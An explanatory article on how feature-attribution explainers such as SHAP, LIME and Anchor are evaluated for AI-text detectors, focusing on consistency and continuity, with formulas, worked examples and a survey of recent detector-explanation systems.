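# Consistency and continuity as tests of explanations for text detectors

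## Text detectors and the explanations attached to their verdicts

A text detector is a program that labels a document as human-written or machine-generated. Most detectors return only the label and a probability. A feature attribution gives each word a score that estimates how much it pushed the detector towards its label. The procedure that computes these scores is called an explainer. The best-known explainers, SHAP and LIME, treat the detector as a black box. They feed it altered copies of the document and record how its output changes.

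An explainer returns scores for any document, even when they are poor. Two of the tests researchers use to judge these scores measure stability. Consistency is agreement between repeated runs on the same document, and continuity is agreement between the explanation of a document and those of slightly edited versions that keep its label. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) ran both tests in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, as part of the first systematic evaluation of explainers for text detectors. The paper grew out of Schoenegger's (2024) master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, which covers the detectors and explainers at greater length.

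### Why a bare verdict is not enough

In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) imagine a professor who pastes a student's essay into a detector, gets back "95% AI", and accuses the student. She cannot defend the charge at the hearing because the detector gave her only a percentage, without identifying any evidence in the essay. This also leaves the student with no specific evidence to rebut.

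False accusations are bound to happen when detectors are used at scale. Turnitin, whose detector is among the most widely used, states a false positive rate below 1% for whole documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues, 2026). At a rate of 1%, a detector would wrongly flag ten thousand out of a million honestly written essays. Published performance figures also vary widely between papers. Creo and Ranganath collected the AUROC scores that different papers give for one detector, Fast-DetectGPT. AUROC is the probability that a random machine-generated text gets a higher score than a random human-written one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector's developers reported 0.9887, while later papers reported 0.8405, 0.5533 and 0.4632. A professor has no way of knowing which of these figures applies to the essay she is checking.

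In principle, word scores could help her. If the verdict depends on a stock phrase that the student's teachers recommend, she can discount it. Researchers also use the scores to find out what detectors respond to. Schoenegger found eight earlier papers that applied explainers to detectors, seven of them with SHAP. In most of these papers, the researchers inspected individual explanations by eye and reported patterns, such as ChatGPT describing restaurants in general terms where human reviewers recount a visit. None of the eight papers checked whether the explanations were sound.

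Explanations are harder to check in text detection than in most text classification. When a classifier labels a film review as negative and the explainer highlights "terrible", any reader can see that the explainer is on the right track. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, point out that text detection has no ground truth for explanations, because nobody knows which words ought to matter. An explanation that highlights "of" and "the" might be right or worthless, and readers can't tell which.

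### The three detectors

Two of the three detectors in the main study are fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters that was first trained on unlabelled text. Developers turn it into a detector by adding an output layer and continuing the training on documents whose origin is known. Guo and colleagues did this in 2023 with human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Solaiman and colleagues had done it in 2019 with web pages and the output of GPT-2, a much earlier model. On the study's documents, the Guo detector was right 99% of the time and the Solaiman detector 92%. The Guo detector had an advantage because the test documents come from the corpus that Guo and colleagues published with it. The Solaiman detector was not trained on ChatGPT's writing, so its 92% is arguably more impressive.

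The third detector, DetectGPT, works without labelled examples, which is what "zero-shot" means. Its inventors, Mitchell and colleagues, noticed that a machine-generated text tends to sit near a local peak of probability. If one rewrites small parts of it, a language model finds the result clearly less probable than the original. Rewriting a human text makes less difference on average. DetectGPT therefore generates random rewrites $z$ of a document $x$ and computes the gap

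$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \text{average of } \log p(z),$$

where $p$ is the probability under a scoring language model. If $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold, the label is "machine-generated".

DetectGPT's rewrites are random, so two runs on the same document can give different values of $d$, and different labels if the document lies near the threshold. This noise also affects any explainer applied to DetectGPT.

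Limits on computation made DetectGPT's scores noisier. An explainer may query the detector a thousand times for a single document, and at DetectGPT's usual 100 rewrites per query, one explanation would require 100,000 generated texts. Schoenegger and colleagues used five rewrites and a small scoring model, Pythia with 70 million parameters, which reduced the time per verdict from about 6.3 seconds to 0.9. This version was 74% accurate. An average over five random draws has a standard error about four and a half times that of an average over a hundred, so some of the instability found with this detector comes from the reduced configuration rather than from DetectGPT as designed.

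### How LIME, SHAP and Anchor work

A detector might give the sentence "In conclusion, sleep is important for health." a 0.91 probability of being machine-generated, and 0.50 when a mask token (a placeholder for a missing word) replaces each word. The three explainers might then give the explanations below, with LIME limited to three words. All the numbers are invented.

| Word | SHAP | LIME | In the Anchor rule |
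|---|---|---|---|
| In | +0.06 | +0.07 | no |
| conclusion | +0.21 | +0.24 | yes |
| sleep | −0.04 | – | no |
| is | +0.01 | – | no |
| important | +0.12 | +0.15 | yes |
| for | +0.01 | – | no |
| health | +0.04 | – | no |

A positive score means that the word pushed the detector towards "machine-generated", a negative one that it pushed towards "human-written".

**LIME** replaces the detector, in the neighbourhood of one document, with a model simple enough to read. It makes many copies of the document and masks a random selection of words in each. A row of ones and zeros, $z'$, records which words survived. The detector then scores every copy, and LIME fits a linear model to the results:

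$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i.$$

The fit minimises the weighted squared differences between $g(z')$ and the detector's output, with more weight on copies that are more similar to the original. The coefficient $\phi_i$ is the score of word $i$. To keep the explanation short, LIME scores only a fixed number of words, ten by default.

LIME's default is 5,000 masked copies, but Schoenegger and colleagues used 1,000 for the two RoBERTa detectors and 500 for DetectGPT so that LIME would take about as long as SHAP. That was roughly 30 seconds per explanation for the RoBERTa detectors and 415 seconds for DetectGPT. A hundred-word document has about $10^{30}$ possible masked copies, so even the default covers only a tiny fraction of them.

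**SHAP** borrows from cooperative game theory, where the problem is to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the change in the detector's output between the fully masked document and the complete one. The Shapley value of a word is its average contribution over all the orders in which the words could appear:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

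$N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $f(S)$ is the output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The scores add up to the whole change, which in the example is 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41, the sum of the SHAP column. (Lundberg and Lee, who devised SHAP, list "consistency" among its mathematical properties. They mean that a word's score never falls when the model changes so as to rely on it more, which has nothing to do with agreement between runs.)

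Nobody can compute the full sum for a hundred words. The version of SHAP in the study, the Partition Explainer, saves work by arranging the words in a tree of groups. A fixed rule builds the tree, so the same document always gets the same tree. The explainer then computes Owen values, which are like Shapley values but use only the orders that keep the members of a group together. Suppose the tree first splits the example into "In conclusion" and "sleep is important for health". The detector gives 0.74 when only the first group is visible and 0.61 when only the second is. Adding the first group to an empty document raises the output by 0.24 (from 0.50 to 0.74). Adding it when the second group is already there raises the output by 0.30 (from 0.61 to 0.91). The first group's credit is the average, 0.27. The same calculation gives the second group 0.14. The explainer then divides each group's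 credit among its parts in the same way until it reaches single words. The first group's 0.27 becomes 0.06 for "In" and 0.21 for "conclusion".

**Anchor** produces a rule instead of scores. In the example, the rule would be that if the document contains "conclusion" and "important", the detector labels it "machine-generated" in 78% of cases. The cases are rewrites of the document that keep the rule's words and change others. A rule's precision is the share of these rewrites that keep the original label, and a rule qualifies once its precision reaches a target $\tau$. A rule that lists every word of the document would always qualify but explain nothing, so Anchor also selects for high coverage, which is the share of all rewrites to which the rule applies, including rewrites in which the rule's own words may change. The search starts from small sets of words, extends them one word at a time,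 and keeps only the most precise candidates for the next round.

With its usual settings, Anchor often failed to finish a single document within an hour. Schoenegger and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.75, capped the search at 200 rewrites per candidate rule, and let a small language model change at most 20% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each rewrite. An explanation then took about five minutes for the RoBERTa detectors and fifteen for DetectGPT. With these limits, the search may stop before it finds a good rule, so the results for Anchor apply only to this faster version.

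All three explainers assume that the detector behaves sensibly on damaged text. This is fairly harmless for sentiment analysis, but a detector may well respond to coherence, and a document full of mask tokens is not coherent. Some of what the explainer measures could therefore be the detector's reaction to the damage. Schoenegger compared several ways of removing words, found none that worked equally well for all three detectors, and chose mask tokens for LIME and SHAP.

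### The texts, and their age

The documents come from the question-answering corpus of Guo and colleagues, which pairs human answers with answers by ChatGPT. Schoenegger removed two of its sources because leftovers from web crawling, such as stray spaces at the ends of sentences, made the human answers trivial to spot. The remaining sources cover finance, medicine and computer science. Of their answers, 1,016 were between 50 and 150 words long, and the study used 305 of these, about half human and half machine. Three detectors classified each answer, which gave each explainer 915 verdicts to explain, 810 correct and 105 wrong. Judging by the detectors' accuracies, about three quarters of the wrong verdicts came from DetectGPT.

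These detectors and texts are now old. Creo and Ranganath tested sixteen detectors on 5,000 texts from ten public collections. The Solaiman detector (listed as OpenAI RoBERTa) reached an AUROC of 0.777, and the Guo detector (listed as ChatGPT-D) reached 0.697. A year earlier, Yuan and colleagues tested the Guo detector on two datasets of customer-service dialogues, where its macro-F1 scores were 0.58 and 0.40. Macro-F1 averages performance over the two classes and has a maximum of 1. These detectors are not suitable for use in 2026. The explainers are much less dated, and SHAP in particular is still used in new systems, so the study's findings about explainers matter more than its findings about any one detector.

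### Detectors and explanations in 2025 and 2026

Plain lists of signed word scores are still used. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026) presents one for a recent detector, with "conclusion" at +0.12 and "model's" at +0.09, both towards the AI label. Consistency and continuity apply to such a list as they do to the invented table above.

Other systems score features beyond individual words. Pudasaini and colleagues built classifiers on 30 measurable properties of a text, such as readability and the share of distinct words, and used SHAP to score the properties. The most influential ones differed markedly between two benchmark collections, which suggests that the classifiers had learned quirks of each collection rather than a general mark of machine writing. This is useful for a developer to know but would not help much at a hearing. *SV-Detect* (2026) combines one score from each layer of a language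 model, and its analysis shows which layers carry the signal and where in the text it is concentrated.

A popular way to make detector scores readable is to explain them in sentences. *NotAI.AI* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) feeds 22 features into a classifier made of decision trees. Fifteen describe style and readability, six measure how predictable the sentences are to a language model (an idea derived from DetectGPT), and one is the score of a separate neural detector. TreeSHAP, a variant of SHAP for tree models, scores the features, and a language model writes a short rationale based on the strongest ones. The system wrongly flagged 71 of 1,340 human-written test texts (5.3%) as AI-generated.

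Two other language models then judged whether the rationales matched the scores, and passed 98.6% and 94.5% of them. Because both judges approved nearly everything, they would often agree by chance, and their actual agreement was only slightly higher than that (a kappa coefficient of 0.103, where 1 is perfect agreement). They did not assess the quality of the scores themselves. The second most influential of the 22 features is the neural detector's score, so when that feature decides a case, the explanation amounts to another detector's verdict.

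Yuan and colleagues use fixed templates where NotAI.AI uses a language model. Their system, EMMM, looks for chatbots that impersonate customers in service dialogues. A method related to SHAP picks out up to three words and three dialogue acts per utterance. A dialogue act is what the speaker is doing, such as stating a preferred hotel area. The template then puts the selected words and acts into sentences for an operator with no technical training. In a survey of 13 people, 69% of the 52 responses favoured the resulting report over raw scores. The survey was small, and it measured which format people preferred, not whether they understood the detector better.

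*ExaGPT* (Koike, Kaneko and colleagues, 2025) explains its verdicts with similar passages instead of word scores. It cuts a document into passages of up to 20 tokens and, for each one, finds the ten most similar passages in a store of texts of known origin. If most of these neighbours are machine-generated, the passage counts towards a verdict of "machine". The user sees the neighbours and can judge how close the match is.

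Koike and colleagues also ran a test close to what the professor needs. They showed people a verdict with its evidence and asked whether the verdict was correct. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. People were right 61.5% of the time with ExaGPT's examples (59 of 96 judgments) and 47.9% of the time with SHAP scores on a RoBERTa detector (46 of 96), which is no better than guessing. The gap between the two methods is only suggestive, since the judgments came from four annotators, all with a background in language technology.

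Creo and Ranganath object to every method that computes a verdict first and looks for reasons afterwards, because those reasons may not be the real ones. They trained their own system, a large language model called TELL, to copy out the document, mark suspicious or reassuring passages, and write a reason for each along with its verdict. TELL had the best AUROC in their comparison, 0.927, and a panel of five language models preferred its comments to those of human experts 72.3% of the time. But their objection may also apply to TELL. During training, another language model rated how credible each written reason was, and TELL's reward for its reasons depended on that rating. This favours reasons that sound right, which may not be the ones that produced the verdict. Creo and Ranganath also warn that an explanation can anchor readers to a wrong verdict, and they lacked the budget to test TELL's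 reasons on human judges.

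## What consistency and continuity require

Schoenegger and colleagues took both criteria from a review of how researchers evaluate explanations. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) reviewed 361 papers from major AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 that introduced a new explainer, one in three supported it with only a few plausible-looking examples. To give researchers something better to measure, Nauta and colleagues listed twelve properties of a good explanation.

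Six of the properties concern an explanation's content: correctness (Nauta and colleagues' word for faithfulness), completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity, and covariate complexity, which is how easily people can understand the features the explanation uses. Three concern its presentation (compactness, composition, and confidence), and three concern its user (context, coherence, and controllability). An explanation can do well on one property and badly on another, so Nauta and colleagues want researchers to evaluate each property separately.

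### Identical inputs, identical explanations

Consistency means that identical inputs get identical explanations. Nauta and colleagues include two requirements under it. Determinism means that running the explainer again on the same document gives the same explanation. Implementation invariance means that two models get the same explanations if they give the same output for every possible input, even if they work differently inside.

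Schoenegger and colleagues tested only determinism, by explaining each document five times. They would have learned little from testing implementation invariance, because SHAP, LIME and Anchor use only a detector's outputs. If two detectors gave the same output for every text, including texts full of mask tokens, an explainer with the same random draws would return the same explanation for both. The requirement matters more for explainers that use a model's internal weights or gradients. The study also had no pair of detectors with matching outputs. With accuracies of 99% and 74%, the Guo detector and DetectGPT must disagree on at least a quarter of the documents.

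In practice, researchers test implementation invariance on models that are only roughly equivalent. In *EXCODER*, Hahn, Königsfeld and colleagues (2026) trained each of their time-series classifiers five times from different random seeds and compared the resulting explanations. LIME's explanations varied least from seed to seed, while those of two gradient-based explainers varied more. But models trained from different seeds may reach the same label in different ways, and then their explanations ought to differ.

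*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers on evaluating explanations, leaves agreement between models out of its definition of consistency for this reason. It cites the Rashomon effect, in which several models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. It defines consistency as determinism alone, an idea it traces to Andrews and colleagues (1995).

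Researchers rarely measure determinism. Nauta and colleagues found that most papers treat it as a design choice and, if they discuss it at all, do so qualitatively. A developer can make an explainer deterministic by fixing its random seed, but this only makes the scores repeatable, not better. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups, of which only two measure consistency and eighteen measure faithfulness.

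A failure of consistency is easy to interpret when the detector is deterministic. The document, the detector and the verdict are the same in every run, so any difference between the scores comes from the explainer. A failure of continuity is harder to interpret because the document has also changed.

### Similar inputs, similar explanations

An explainer maps each document to a list of scores. Continuity is the smoothness of that mapping, meaning that similar inputs should get similar explanations. Nauta and colleagues limit this to small changes that leave the model's response nearly the same. If an edit flips the label, the explanation should change, and this case falls under contrastivity.

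*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons for wanting continuity. First, an explanation valid for one input should be roughly valid for very similar inputs. Second, people use explanations to predict what a model will do. A professor who learns that the word "conclusion" produced a detector's verdict on an essay will expect it to matter just as much in a draft that differs by one comma.

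Montavon and colleagues had already proposed a way to measure the property in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017). They look for the strongest variation of the explanation anywhere among the possible inputs:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

Here $e(x)$ is the explanation of input $x$. The numerator is the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs. If the ratio never exceeds some fixed number $L$, the function $e$ is called Lipschitz continuous, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant.

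The ratio can be enormous even when the model's output is continuous. For example, an explainer might return the slope of the function $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, a standard building block of neural networks. The inputs −0.001 and 0.001 get nearly the same output (0 and 0.001), but the slope jumps from 0 to 1. The ratio is 1/0.002 = 500, and it grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero from opposite sides. Montavon and colleagues found sharp jumps in the explanations from two early methods applied to deep networks built from this function, although the networks' outputs were continuous.

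A maximum over all pairs also compares inputs that have nothing to do with each other, and there is no reason to expect similar explanations for those. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore search only a neighbourhood $B_\epsilon(x)$, which contains the inputs within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \frac{\|e(x) - e(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}.$$

Suppose an input has two features with values (0.50, 0.50), and its explanation assigns them scores of (0.30, 0.10). A neighbouring input has values (0.53, 0.54) and scores (0.24, 0.18). The inputs are 0.05 apart and the explanations are 0.10 apart, so the ratio is 2. The worst-case estimate $\hat{L}(x)$ is the largest such ratio in the neighbourhood.

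Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst neighbour with an optimiser limited to 200 candidates per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. A search this short can miss the worst neighbour, so the explanations may be less stable than measured. They still found plenty of instability. In one case, an image classifier gave two nearly indistinguishable pictures of a dog the same label, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations looked completely different. Explainers that query the model with altered inputs, such as LIME and SHAP, were less stable than gradient-based ones.

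A value of $\hat{L}$ means little by itself. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola write that no single value is ideal, and they use the estimate only to compare explainers. It also depends on the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that a variant of LIME called C-LIME is Lipschitz continuous with

$$L = \frac{\nabla f_{\max}}{2\sigma},$$

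where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the steepest slope of the model's output and $\sigma$ is the spread of the altered copies around the input. A steeper model weakens the guarantee. A developer can strengthen it by spreading the copies more widely, but the explanation then describes a larger region and may fit the input itself less well.

The ratio also assumes that the explainer is deterministic. LIME draws new masked copies on every run, so its scores for two inputs differ somewhat however close the inputs are. As the inputs get closer, the ratio grows because its denominator approaches zero while its numerator does not. Poor consistency therefore also makes continuity look poor, and a continuity score is hard to interpret without a consistency score.

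### Why the ratio is hard to define for text

Text can't be changed as gradually as an image, where a pixel can be made 1% brighter. The smallest edit that leaves a normal sentence usually adds, removes or replaces a whole word.

One can still measure the distance in the denominator by counting edits. *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers* (2023) measures distance in whole words, for documents of equal length, so the distance is always a whole number. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) recommends the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. This distance also works for texts of different lengths.

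Both are distances in the mathematical sense, but they are crude. Replacing "important" with "vital" counts as one edit, and so does replacing it with "useless". Two different documents are always at least one edit apart, so the denominator cannot approach zero as it did for $\max(0, x)$. Every deterministic explainer is therefore technically continuous on text, and we can distinguish good explainers from bad ones only by how much their explanations change.

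*Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (2022) applies the same ratio to text classifiers, dividing the change in the explanation by a distance between the two texts. An explainer whose output changes only under heavy edits therefore counts as more robust than one whose output changes under edits nobody would notice. This does not settle which distance suits a text detector.

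Similarity of meaning is a poor basis for deciding which texts should have similar explanations when the model is a text detector, because the detector depends on wording, which a measure of meaning is designed to ignore. In the corpus behind the detector study, people and ChatGPT answer the same questions, and a good detector gives the two answers opposite labels even if they have the same content. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (2024), which works with images, uses the principle that "similar semantics should have similar explanations". That principle would suit a classifier of film reviews, whose labels depend on what the reviewer thought of the film.

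Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola offered a weaker version of their estimate for discrete inputs, which takes the maximum only over neighbours already in a dataset. They applied it to COMPAS, a set of criminal defendants' records with categorical features, using about 600 test cases as possible neighbours. The weaker version is unlikely to work for the 305 answers in the detector study, since hardly any two of them will be near-copies.

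Schoenegger and colleagues generated their own neighbouring documents instead. A language model replaced one token of a document, and they kept the edited version if the detector still gave it the same label. They treated all the edited versions of a document as equally close to it, so their measure does not divide by distance. They used Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement coefficient, to measure how well the explanations of these versions matched.

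The Lipschitz estimate depends on the single most damaging neighbour, while the detector study pools five edits chosen at random. An explainer could therefore pass the detector study's test and still fail on an edit chosen to break it.

### Similar documents, different reasoning

A continuity test assumes that the model treats similar inputs similarly. Montavon and colleagues note that they implicitly assume the model's output is continuous as well. The detector study assumes that documents the detector treats as similar should have similar explanations. But nobody knows how the detector compares documents, which is why people want explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues use the unchanged label as a proxy for this similarity.

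The proxy can fail. Imagine a detector that gives a 0.91 probability of "machine-generated" to any text that contains "conclusion". It gives 0.90 to texts that lack this word but contain both "short" and "vital", and 0.50 to everything else. For two sentences that differ by one word, the exact Shapley values are as follows:

| Word | "In conclusion, sleep is vital for health." | "In short, sleep is vital for health." |
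|---|---|---|
| conclusion / short | +0.41 | +0.20 |
| vital | 0 | +0.20 |
| every other word | 0 | 0 |

Both sentences get the same label, and their probabilities differ by only 0.01. Both explanations are correct, but they give "vital" different scores because the word has no effect in one sentence and supplies half of the evidence in the other. A continuity test would penalize the explainer for this difference. An explainer that gave "vital" the same score in both sentences would do better on the test but describe the detector less accurately.

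Real detectors could easily behave like this. RoBERTa processes each word in the context of all the others, so replacing one word can change what the rest of the sentence contributes. DetectGPT's score uses the probability of each word given the words before it, so one replacement can change the probability of every later word. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that some of their edited documents may have kept the label for new reasons, and that their test may underestimate the explainers as a result. A stricter filter that also required a similar probability would not have caught the example above.

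Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose determines whether it should be more stable than the model it explains. Someone debugging a model needs an exact account of what influenced the output, including accidental influences that would vanish after a small edit. An explanation that keeps to the stable influences is better for understanding the subject matter, so on this view a linguist who studies machine writing has reason to want high continuity. The professor at the hearing is closer to the debugger. If replacing one word would give the verdict a different basis, whoever defends the student ought to know, and an explainer that hid this would be unfair to the student.

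### One idea under several names

Researchers have not settled on names for these criteria. Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues found that authors often name similar properties differently because they measure them in different ways. Their own paper, *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023), defines consistency as agreement between repeated runs but calls the check "implementation invariance", a term Nauta and colleagues use for agreement between equivalent models.

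Continuity has the most alternative names. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola call it "robustness" in the paper that introduced the local estimate. In a companion paper, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), they call it "stability", which they describe as how "consistent" the explanations are for neighbouring examples. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) also measures "stability", but as the largest change in the explanation within a given radius, without dividing by the change in the input, so its values are not comparable with Lipschitz estimates.

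Other authors use the term "sensitivity" and treat a high value as a fault. But Schoenegger and colleagues use "sensitive" as praise for an explainer whose scores change when the label changes.

Dembinsky and colleagues document several more overlaps between terms. Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, whose 2018 scheme two later works adopted, use "stability" to cover both small edits and repeated runs, and "consistency" for agreement between different models trained on the same data. Dembinsky and colleagues themselves chose "continuity" to avoid confusion with the robustness of the model, but they use it more broadly than Nauta and colleagues do, to include resistance to deliberate manipulation of the input or the model. In their review, "reliability" describes the technical side of an explanation's quality in general, while in statistics it usually means agreement between repeated measurements,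 which is close to consistency.

"Consistency" also has two other meanings, which don't involve repeated runs or small edits. One is a mathematical property of SHAP. The other is a measure of faithfulness that Dasgupta and colleagues use in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022). It is the probability that inputs with the same explanation also get the same prediction, as *DISCRET* (2024) spells out. Suppose Anchor returns the rule "conclusion, important" for eleven documents. If the detector labels one of them "machine-generated" and gives nine of the other ten the same label, the estimated consistency for that document is 0.9.

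This test reverses the direction of continuity, which starts from similar inputs and compares their explanations. The test works when explanations are short rules that many documents share. SHAP gives every word in a document its own decimal score, so practically no two documents have the same explanation, which leaves no matches to count. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge that when there are too many different explanations, nobody can verify their faithfulness in this way.

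## Turning agreement between explanations into a number

To measure consistency or continuity, researchers must write each explanation as a vector, a list with one score per word, and then use a formula to turn two or more vectors into a single number. The usual formulas can give very different results. The table shows three invented four-word documents that an explainer has scored twice.

| Difference between the runs | Run A | Run B | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Top-2 Jaccard | Interval alpha |
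|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score doubles | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| The minor words swap scores | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 10, 1, 2, 3 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| One score changes sign | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, −3, 2, 1 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.11 |

The Jaccard column measures how much the runs overlap in the two words with the largest absolute scores. The last column is a version of Krippendorff's alpha, the coefficient that Schoenegger and colleagues used for both criteria.

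### Correlation coefficients

Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the scores of word $i$ in the two runs, $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ the average scores, and $n$ the number of words. Pearson's correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Pearson's $r$ equals 1 whenever the points $(a_i, b_i)$ lie on a rising straight line. Doubling every score in one run, or adding 5 to every score, doesn't change it. Words with extreme scores have the most influence. When the minor words swap scores in the table, $r$ stays at 0.92 because both runs give the top word a 10.

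Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores. If no two words tie, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of word $i$.

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of words. A pair is concordant if both runs rank the same word higher, and discordant if they rank the two words in opposite orders. With $C$ concordant and $D$ discordant pairs,

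$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Both rank correlations treat a swap at the bottom of the list like a swap at the top. This is a problem for SHAP, which scores every word. In a document of 100 words, ten words might matter and keep the same order in every run, while the other ninety have tiny scores and come out in random order. Of the 4,950 pairs of words, 4,005 consist of two unimportant words, and these pairs are as likely to be discordant as concordant. The average $\tau$ is therefore only 945/4,950, or 0.19, even though the runs agree on everything a reader would care about. Spearman's correlation would average 0.27.

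With LIME, the difficulty is ties. With its default of ten words, the other ninety in the same document all have a score of zero. A tied pair is neither concordant nor discordant, and by the formula above even two identical LIME explanations get a $\tau$ of 0.19. A variant called tau-b corrects for this:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(P-T_a)(P-T_b)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs, and $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the numbers of tied pairs in each run. Two identical explanations now score 1.

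Spearman's correlation gives tied words their average rank. If LIME's ten nonzero scores are all positive, the ninety words that score zero share rank 55.5. A word that scores 0.01 in one run and misses the top ten in the next can drop from rank 10 to rank 55.5, although its score has hardly changed.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count the signs of the scores. A common choice is to rank words by the absolute value of their scores, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does. In its example, an explainer gives four features the scores 0.1, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.2, and the second feature ranks first. If another run gave that feature +0.9, the ranking would stay the same. For a text detector, the strongest evidence for "human-written" would have become the strongest evidence for "machine-generated", but the measured agreement would still be perfect.

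### Overlap among the top words

People who use explanations mostly look at the top-ranked features. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who work with explainers such as LIME and SHAP. Twenty-one of them called the set of top features the most critical piece of information, and they typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen also cared about the signs of these features and eighteen about their order.

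The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two sets of top words, $A$ and $B$:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Suppose two runs each select 10 words from a document of 100 and have 5 in common. Together they select 15 different words, so $J$ is 5/15, or 0.33. Krishna and colleagues instead divide by the length of each list, which gives 5/10, or 0.5, and call this feature agreement. Counting every word on which the runs agree, including the 85 that both leave out, gives 90% raw agreement. This overstates how similar the explanations are, because most words are unimportant in any explanation.

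Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions of feature agreement. Rank agreement counts a shared top word only if it has the same position in both lists. Sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both.

All of these measures depend on a cutoff. If the tenth and eleventh words trade places, the overlap changes, even if their scores are almost equal. If the first and tenth words trade places, the overlap stays the same. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) softens the cutoff by comparing the top words of the two lists, then the top two, then the top three, and so on down to a depth $k$:

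$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{k} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{:d}\cap B_{:d}|}{d}.$$

$A_{:d}$ is the set of the first $d$ words in list $A$, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. With $p = 0.5$, the comparison of the top words has a weight of 0.5 and that of the top two a weight of 0.25. With $p = 0.9$, these weights are 0.1 and 0.09, so words further down matter more than they do with $p = 0.5$. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023), a study of LIME on text classifiers, prefers RBO to Jaccard, Kendall and Spearman because RBO accounts for both which words are listed and where they rank, and gives words outside the top few a small influence.

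### Krippendorff's alpha

Klaus Krippendorff developed alpha for people who code qualitative material. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024) give interviews and digital media as examples. Several coders assign a value to each unit of the material, such as a category for each answer in an interview, and alpha measures how well they agree. For explanations, the runs take the place of the coders and the words take the place of the units. The general formula is

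$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement one would expect by chance. In the version for numerical scores, called interval alpha, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between two runs' scores for the same word. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the whole pool, whichever words and runs they come from.

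If the runs agree perfectly, $D_o$ is 0 and alpha is 1. If two scores for the same word differ as much, on average, as two scores drawn at random from the pool, alpha is 0. If they differ more, alpha is negative.

The scores (4, 3, 2, 1) and (8, 6, 4, 2) from the table differ by 4, 3, 2 and 1. The squares of these differences are 16, 9, 4 and 1, and their average is 7.5, which is $D_o$. The pool contains eight scores, which form 28 pairs. The squared differences within these pairs add up to 300, so $D_e$ is 300/28, or 10.71. Alpha is therefore

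$$1 - \frac{7.5}{10.71} = 0.30,$$

although Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations are all 1.

Alpha measures agreement, not correlation, so it reaches 1 only if every word gets the same score in every run. This is the right requirement for consistency. If a professor runs an explainer twice on the same text, and "conclusion" adds 0.10 to the detector's probability in the first explanation and 0.20 in the second, she has reason to complain even if the ranking of the words is unchanged.

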